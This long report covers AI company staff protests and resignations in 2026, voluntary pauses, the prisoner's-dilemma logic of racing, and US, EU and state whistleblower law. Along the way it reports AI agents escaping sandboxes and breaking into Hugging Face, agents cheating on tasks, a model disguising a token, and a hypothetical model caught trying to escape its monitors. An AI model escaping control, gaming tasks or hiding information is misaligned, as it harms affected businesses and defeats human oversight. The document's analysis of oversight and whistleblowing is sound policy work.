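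Both companies joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* described it as an agreement for the industry to police itself, with four layers of oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", so it has no legal force. The White House clearly caused this change, since it called the companies together, though staff had been asking Washington for something stronger.

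Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article. The article also quoted Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Google's signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for the means to slow recursive self-improvement.

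Google appears not to have disclosed a break-in like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that an embarrassing accident slows a company more than staff signatures do. The comparison is loose because a much smaller share of Google's staff signed, and Google may have paused work without announcing it.

### Moves in the other direction

The most important loosening of a safety rule came before the summer's incidents. On 24 February Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. In the old policy, the company promised to stop training stronger models if it could not guarantee adequate protections. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now publishes safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap"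 instead.

Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy its promise to stop training. According to gu-log's critical blog summary, *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), OpenAI and Google published similar frameworks, but no other company made that promise, and the Trump administration pushed for less regulation. Anthropic did not want to be the only company bound by such a rule. The actions of rivals and governments explain the change in its promise better than anything staff did.

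Anthropic then paused or delayed work several times without the promise, but staff have lost a rule they could cite. If some of Anthropic's researchers think in January that the next model still isn't safe to train, they can no longer simply ask whether training it would break the company's promise.

Both companies also kept releasing models. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Two days later it began releasing Astra, with its most dangerous abilities restricted. It released versions of GPT-6.2 on 17 and 23 November. Anthropic released updates to its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Staff who wanted to stop training new models have therefore got much less of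 what they wanted than colleagues who wanted better sandboxes.

### Would a company withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted in 2024 that catching a model misbehaving might change surprisingly little. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagined a company whose models do most of its research and whose monitors catch a model trying to escape. Worried employees think this is reason enough to stop using the model, and they ask the company to do so.

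Their colleagues disagree, saying that models often do strange things, that this one was trained on plenty of fiction about rogue machines, and that one episode does not prove a consistent plan. They add that the company's rivals are only a few months behind and may be less careful. The model is also extremely useful, so the company fixes the immediate problem and carries on.

The events of 2026 suggest that a company will not explain away every warning. OpenAI stopped some training within days in July and again in September, and it paused its long-running model over behaviour that had harmed almost no one. It also did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October.

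The later part of the prediction was more accurate. OpenAI gave its long-running model back to staff after improving it and adding a monitor. It restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. No company is known to have permanently given up a model because of how it behaved. Keeping the models may have been right if the repairs worked, but the company in his scenario would also believe that its repairs had worked.

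There are also signs of the disputes he expected. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings. The company attributed its breaches partly to the way testers had set up the evaluation, which is probably true but is also what a colleague who wanted to keep the model would say. OpenAI has written a rule that shifts the burden of proof in such arguments to whoever doubts the warning. When its monitoring reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

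Shlegeris's scenario remains mostly untested, because he was writing about a model that secretly pursued its own goals. The agents of 2026 were mainly cheating to get better results on a task, and engineers could find a cause for that and try to fix it. A model that deliberately deceived its makers would be harder to fix, and its deception would be harder to prove. The companies also increasingly depend on their models for research, so each pause will disrupt their work more than the last.

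### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Executives and employees give the same explanation for continuing, which Axios compared to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, with these invented payoffs:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

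A and B each gain one point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of those who raced, the penalty would have to be more than two points. An agreement to slow down therefore needs some way of checking that both sides keep to it.

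OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly paused alone, although this account seems to show that no company ever would. This is probably because they paused mostly over dangers that could hurt them directly. A company whose agents break into another business risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so a better sandbox is in its interest whatever its rivals do. A general slowdown makes everyone safer, but the company that slows down bears the commercial cost. Staff who ask for a general slowdown are therefore arguing against the company's interests, while those who ask for protection against direct dangers can appeal to them.

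The argument that no company can slow down alone can also be an excuse, because an executive who makes it does not have to explain why their own company can't wait another month. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can wait at least six weeks, and its shares rose on the day it announced the delay.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that Altman supported him. Pachocki expects AI to help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and fears that monitoring won't keep up.

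Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read and write text in units called tokens, and researchers record the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.70. If he is using natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of roughly 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

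Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its scores per token are lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, it scores 0.70. If the other splits it into 125, it scores 0.56 and appears to be far past the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, so the proposal may still work despite this flaw.

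Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then called on 30 November for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They want the first safety check to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They also acknowledged that OpenAI's own pauses had put it at a disadvantage against competitors. Neither proposal set a limit or a starting date.

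Common limits are close to what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for in July, and the statement probably made it easier for OpenAI to propose them. But Pachocki can put a proposal directly to Altman, so his success is weak evidence of what an ordinary signer could achieve. OpenAI has also decided to publish its perplexity scores over time. If it keeps them up to date, outsiders can see whether it enters Pachocki's range before anyone has agreed on a limit.

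## Does resigning in protest change a company?

A resignation can put pressure on a company, but it also removes a critic. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that managers take complaints more seriously when the people complaining could easily leave. He also argued that the people who care most about quality, and would complain the most, tend to leave first.

Hirschman started with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who minded most sent their goods by road instead of demanding better trains. Public money covered the railways' losses, so managers could ignore the lost business.

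Suppose 20 of a company's 100 staff are alarmed about its models, and 10 of them resign. The alarmed share of the remaining 90 falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. To bring it back to 20 per cent, the resignations would have to alarm 8 of the 80 colleagues who weren't alarmed. If the company replaces the people who left with 10 who aren't alarmed, the resignations would have to alarm 10 colleagues.

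Threatening to resign has one advantage over resigning, since the company can still keep its staff by giving in. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft in 2023, they got him back within days without having to leave. A resignation is harder to undo, so it gives managers a reason to change only if they expect more people to leave.

Quitting also protects people less from a public danger than from a bad job. Hirschman pointed out that people can't fully escape an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who quits because a company's models may be dangerous is still exposed to any harm they cause.

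### The founders of Anthropic, 2021

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. They were worried about OpenAI's safety protocols and argued that their own approach was more responsible, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report reprinted by KSL. They objected to how the company worked rather than to anything a particular model had done, although three of them had signed the GPT-2 announcement.

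Leaving OpenAI let Anthropic's founders write the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to persuade OpenAI's managers. OpenAI later published a similar framework. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If this worked, the founders may have influenced OpenAI more as rivals than they could have as employees.

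They also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and so another reason to hurry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026. Even a careful company can speed up an industry by joining it. Nobody can know whether the founders would have done more good by staying, since they might have lost the arguments at OpenAI.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024

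Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He had been disagreeing with the company's leaders, according to Fortune (2025), and his team reportedly never received the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had promised.

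Sutskever did not publicly cite safety concerns when he left, but he had voted to remove Altman six months earlier. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of an Atlantic article, quoted him telling directors that Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Both men objected mainly to how the company behaved.

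Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI then closed Leike's team and spread its work among other groups. By August, eight more safety researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did drop exit agreements that restricted what departing staff could say, but only after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left.

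The OpenAI departures best fit Hirschman's warning about losing the people most likely to complain. Leike, Schulman and several others moved to Anthropic, so the field kept their skills, but they could no longer object from inside OpenAI. Departures like these may help explain why Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at about three times the rate of OpenAI's.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation, day by day

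Jacob Coxon was an unlikely protester. A former OpenAI colleague called him a "normal researcher" in a Wall Street Journal profile, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon said he had noticed when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, but their resignations did not move him to act at the time. He said he had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if the world ever needed one.

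He later joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned and left the industry, he moved from pretraining to safety research, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought attacks like the one on Hugging Face had made agreements between US companies more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. In his last post, which appears in translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

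Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that evening that Coxon was correct. He estimated the chance of extinction and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also agreed, speaking in a personal capacity. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

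By 9 September the posts had reached more than 100 million people, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic, in its risk report, considered current models unlikely to gain such power. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had always been open about the risks and built its models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. That week Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, estimated a 70 per cent risk of extinction without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

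On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

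- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The same day, Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. The next day, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He took the resignation as a criticism of the industry, not of Anthropic. Coxon had told interviewers that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but his first post had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

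### What did the resignation cause?

The resignation probably brought out opinions that Anthropic's staff already held. Hubinger wrote about what "we really do earnestly believe", and Coxon rejected the label of whistleblower because he thought he was only saying in public what researchers said privately. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) uses the term "preference cascade" for this process, in which, as in the threshold models, each person who speaks makes it easier for the next.

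Few people spoke, though. Paddo counted the safety researcher Joe Benton among the Anthropic employees who agreed, but the Journal reported that he had left in late August for METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. His agreement is therefore evidence of what recent rather than current staff think.

Paddo also compared the 169 million views that Coxon's first post had by 13 September with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's. Sharma led a safeguards team at Anthropic until February 2026. Paddo attributes the difference to senior colleagues agreeing with Coxon. This is plausible, but Coxon also had more help and better timing, since he posted after a summer of break-ins. The Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his thread, and people at AI safety nonprofits quickly shared the thread. Sharma's letter was harder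 to confirm because, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he warned that "the world is in peril" without saying exactly why he was leaving.

The order of events doesn't show that Coxon's resignation caused Amodei's essay. The resignation was not one of the two reasons Amodei gave. In July, more than a thousand people, including Amodei, had asked for ways to pace AI development, and Anthropic had already changed its practices by 31 August. Manton Reece's blog quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which suggests that executives were considering it before Coxon left. An offer to let outsiders work inside the company probably took more than four days to prepare.

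But the essay links to a warning that OpenAI's chief scientist published on about 7 September, so Amodei was still working on it around the time of the resignation. He may have brought its publication forward. Coxon may also have made it easier for rival executives to support Amodei, since by then the public was alarmed and silence would have looked bad. The resignation probably sped up the announcement and drew much more attention to it, but is unlikely to have produced the policy.

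Amodei also didn't adopt Coxon's remedy. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon was prepared to ban improvements for a time. Paddo's conclusion that Amodei gave up nothing and changed nothing by agreeing is too harsh, because a company that admits evaluators gives up some control over what outsiders learn. By the end of November, Amodei was also proposing such evaluators as a principle for legislation, according to thezvi. Karpf raised a more serious objection, asking why the public should trust the industry to police itself when Amodei's company was about to sell shares and was competing so successfully.

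According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leadership dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

In October, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI after more than three years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He objected to the company's culture, and Financial Express reported that he thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care" it needed. He also criticised its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared.

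Robinson gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his examples and called such incidents typical of an industry where people work so fast and flexibly. He saw the agents' behaviour as evidence about the company's conduct. Better-behaved agents might have delayed his resignation, but he would still have had reason to object to how OpenAI worked.

He asked companies to borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also wanted new science for controlling autonomous systems. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The reply was true, as OpenAI had recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it didn't answer the criticism that the company relied too much on accidents to learn.

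In November OpenAI described its central stop system and its requirement for a safety case before agents start work. High-hazard industries have long used safety cases, so this was close to what Robinson wanted. His resignation probably had little to do with these changes, because OpenAI had been tightening its rules since August and such systems take time to build. But OpenAI did lose someone who knew from experience how its safety reports fell short.

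### Can anyone test these warnings?

Critics of both resignations objected that nobody can verify or disprove a warning about human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared the staff's probabilities to late-night dormitory talk, because the staff had no framework for calculating them. Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of the two companies plausible and disturbing.

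Estimates like Hubinger's are difficult to check even after the deadline, because survival is only weak evidence against them and nobody would be left to check them after an extinction. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the true chance of extinction within a decade is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the probability of the higher estimate falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because survival was likely under both.

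Risk estimates also sound firmer than they are once news outlets repeat them. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, but Financial Express attributed it to Anthropic. KSL reported that he had put the risk under 10 per cent, when he had written the opposite. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Amodei refused to give a number because the danger depends on choices people have yet to make.

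But researchers can test some of the claims behind the warnings. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argued that a credible forecast should define the event, state its assumptions and explain what would change it. Amodei's fear about a swarm taking over the internet comes close to meeting this standard, since evaluators can measure how well agents spread and resist removal. Coxon's best-known claim is that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An anonymous survey could test whether they believe this, though not whether they are right. Companies should find it easier to act on Robinson's complaint about rushed launches than on a probability of extinction.

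### Staying or leaving

An employee who stays can test models that outsiders have never seen and object before a launch. Anthropic's staff could fix Mythos Preview during training in February because they were there to notice its odd behaviour. A former employee's knowledge quickly goes out of date. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring 'safety culture'*, Leike called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done because the work of controlling powerful AI was so urgent.

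Employees can sometimes speak out without resigning, as Hubinger and Marks did, but their chief executive largely agreed with them. An employee who wanted Anthropic to stop training models altogether might have found it harder to say so.

People who stay in an organisation to influence it risk staying indefinitely. Hirschman noticed that members may stay because they think the organisation would get even worse without them, and this reason grows stronger as the organisation deteriorates. Anthropic's reason for staying in the AI race, as Coxon described it, is much the same.

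Leaving lets a person speak more freely, and giving up shares makes them more credible. The company also loses their labour, but one person's departure has little effect. If a researcher contributes 1 per cent of a company's progress and the company takes three months to find an equally good replacement, it loses 1 per cent of about 91 days, which is less than a day. About 46 such researchers would have to leave at once to match the six-week delay that Anthropic chose for itself.

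The effect of resigning also depends on the person's work. Losing a pretraining researcher may slightly slow a company's development of powerful models, while losing people like Leike and Robinson removes some of its ability to make those models safe. An alarmed safety researcher therefore has a stronger reason to stay than an alarmed capability researcher, unless managers have stopped listening.

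Benton's move to METR suggests a compromise between staying and leaving. Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that should get employee-like access. If companies keep this promise, an alarmed researcher could give up their salary and shares and still see what happens inside. Evaluators could report problems more freely than staff can, but they would still depend on the company to fix them.

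## What channels and protections do alarmed employees have?

Employees who object from inside a company, or who want to speak freely after leaving, depend partly on the law for protection. Most US whistleblower laws cover people who report lawbreaking, but a model can alarm employees without anyone having broken a law.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in as an example. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees, and laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

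Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, then misdescribes the test results in public. If a disaster followed, a prosecutor might find a crime in the company's conduct. But if an employee told a government agency before any disaster and the company fired them, they might have no legal recourse. Congress could close this gap by giving AI employees the kind of protection that railway workers already have when they report hazardous conditions.

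The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect staff of listed companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Frances Haugen similarly complained that Facebook had misled investors, and Anthropic's staff probably gained this protection when the company went public in November. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays for useful reports. Bullock and Arnold put its awards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion, which works out at about $5 million for each successful whistleblower. But if a company honestly described an alarming model to its investors, staff would have no fraud to report.

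### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold point out that the terms would have covered even criticism based on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign even though, according to Sayidali and colleagues, he had nearly $2 million at stake. After the story broke, Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the clause. Vox then reported that company documents with Altman's signature gave OpenAI wide power over former employees' shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, promised not to do so, and told most former staff that they were free to criticise it.

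Press coverage achieved this within days, but only through a promise from one company. Bullock and Arnold note that the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms did not change, so any rival could have copied them. They add that courts might refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet. Someone with $2 million at stake who sees a one in ten chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking, before legal fees.

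### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks they worried about "are not yet regulated". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

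- Companies would not ban criticism of their handling of risk, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former staff could also raise concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

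The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could be mistaken about whether the other channels had failed, and publication can't be undone. As a compromise, the signers wrote that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, staff should use it before going public. By December 2026, parts of the first two requests had become law in California. US law still gives little protection to an AI employee who publishes confidential information about a danger.

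### The law in December 2026

Three sets of rules already protect some AI staff, and a fourth is before the US Congress.

| | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company able to act | Court order against retaliation, legal fees |
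| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive, linked since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities, and in some cases the public | Set by national law; the employer must justify any sanction |
| New York Labor Law, section 740, expanded in 2022 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Usually the employer first, then a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
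| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet passed | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security against theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025, bans contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report. The definition of a covered employee is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks the law covers. A tester who studies deception would qualify, but most pretraining researchers probably would not, nor would a product engineer who notices a model disguising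 a password-like token.

The danger must also be extreme, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused no harm on that scale. Because the law concerns the danger rather than the damage so far, an employee could argue that a later escape might be catastrophic, but they would have to do so while worrying about their job.

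SB 53 also protects staff indirectly. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. When *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. Doing so may now be illegal, and California's older whistleblower statute protects employees in any job who report lawbreaking. A recruiter who learned that the company had skipped a promised test could probably rely on that statute.

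Staff can report a breach of the company's rules only if they can tell that one has happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important steps such as pausing development. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and staff can't report a breach of a promise the company has withdrawn.

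Large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, these are developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, tell employees about their rights each year, and share summaries of reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. These summaries may later serve as evidence that directors were told of a danger.

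### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the act itself. This closes much of the legal gap, because the act makes handling risk carefully a legal duty. Companies that provide the most capable general models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An employee who believes a company is ignoring an alarming test result can therefore report a possible breach, even if the model has not harmed anyone.

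Under the directive, organisations with at least 50 workers must normally have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may go straight to a public authority. They may also go public if nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. Of the rules in the table, this comes closest to the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymous reports to its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

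The directive's main weakness for AI company staff is that each member state writes it into its own employment law, while most of the people who train frontier models work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but might find it hard to use French or Irish law to get back a job in California.

### New York

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers dangers even when no law is broken and sets no threshold of 50 casualties. Since the state legislature amended it, employees need only reasonably believe that the danger exists, according to Central New York Business Journal. They must usually try to tell the employer first. Hogan Lovells' *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law with Sweeping Amendments* lists exceptions, including when the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor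 already knows about the problem and won't correct it. That exception suits an employee who has raised an alarming result several times without effect. Employees have two years to sue.

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May 2025 the bill included protections against retaliation, as Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported, but the final law appears to leave them out. It may still help staff indirectly, because they can report breaches of its new safety duties under the general law. Only staff in the companies' New York offices are likely to benefit.

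### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect a much wider range of staff than SB 53 and has no casualty threshold. It defines an "AI violation" to include a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The employee only has to reasonably believe that this has happened.

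Under the bill, a model's misbehaviour would not be a violation in itself, so an employee would have to say what was wrong with the company's response. Someone who thought that OpenAI restarted training too soon after the Hugging Face break-in might have a case. Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms" or disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. If they are right, Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the chance of extinction would be unprotected for both reasons.

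Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if it made no final decision within 180 days. The bill borrows its burden of proof from a law protecting aviation workers. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

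The bill's compensation might be too small for AI staff. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and wins their case after two years without work. Double back pay comes to $1.6 million. If the researcher also lost $5 million in unvested shares, the total award would depend on whether a court counted the shares as pay or damages, because the bill doesn't mention them. But no contract, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's, could waive the employee's rights.

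The bill has not passed. The official record shows that it went to the Senate's health and labour committee when it was introduced. Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that it was still pending. In June he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July on starting debate, too few votes to proceed.

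Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could still pass after control changes.

### Companies' own channels

After the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that gives staff a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, bans retaliation, and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also went further than OpenAI's hotline by promising that no agreement would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

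*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that few companies describe equally thorough measures. It scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Risk governance, which includes a company's risk culture, had a median of 20 per cent. Most companies could promise much more by copying their rivals, since adopting the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have given a company 75 per cent for governance.

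The governance scores matter because alarmed staff need someone independent to complain to. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies wrote down in late 2025. A company could have a good hotline that it left out of its framework, or a well-written policy that nobody trusts. The scorers also had to use judgement, and they gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. Better measures of a channel would be how many reports it receives, how long the company takes to answer them, and how often they lead to changes.

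Staff at OpenAI seem to have used internal channels before the summer's break-in. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a September New York Times report that employees had raised concerns with executives about security and model monitoring before some of the agents escaped. If so, the problem was at least partly the company's response, which better protection from retaliation would not have fixed.

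### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with one of its technical decisions. An employee with a "differing professional opinion" can make the agency answer it. The main steps are:

1. The employee first tries to settle the matter informally with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, the employee submits a written statement of the agency's position, their own view and what could happen if the agency ignores it.
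3. A programme manager checks that the issue qualifies and sends it to the senior manager responsible.
4. That manager appoints a small panel of people who weren't closely involved in the decision. The employee can suggest one of them.
5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates and writes a report.
6. The senior manager makes a decision and explains it in writing.
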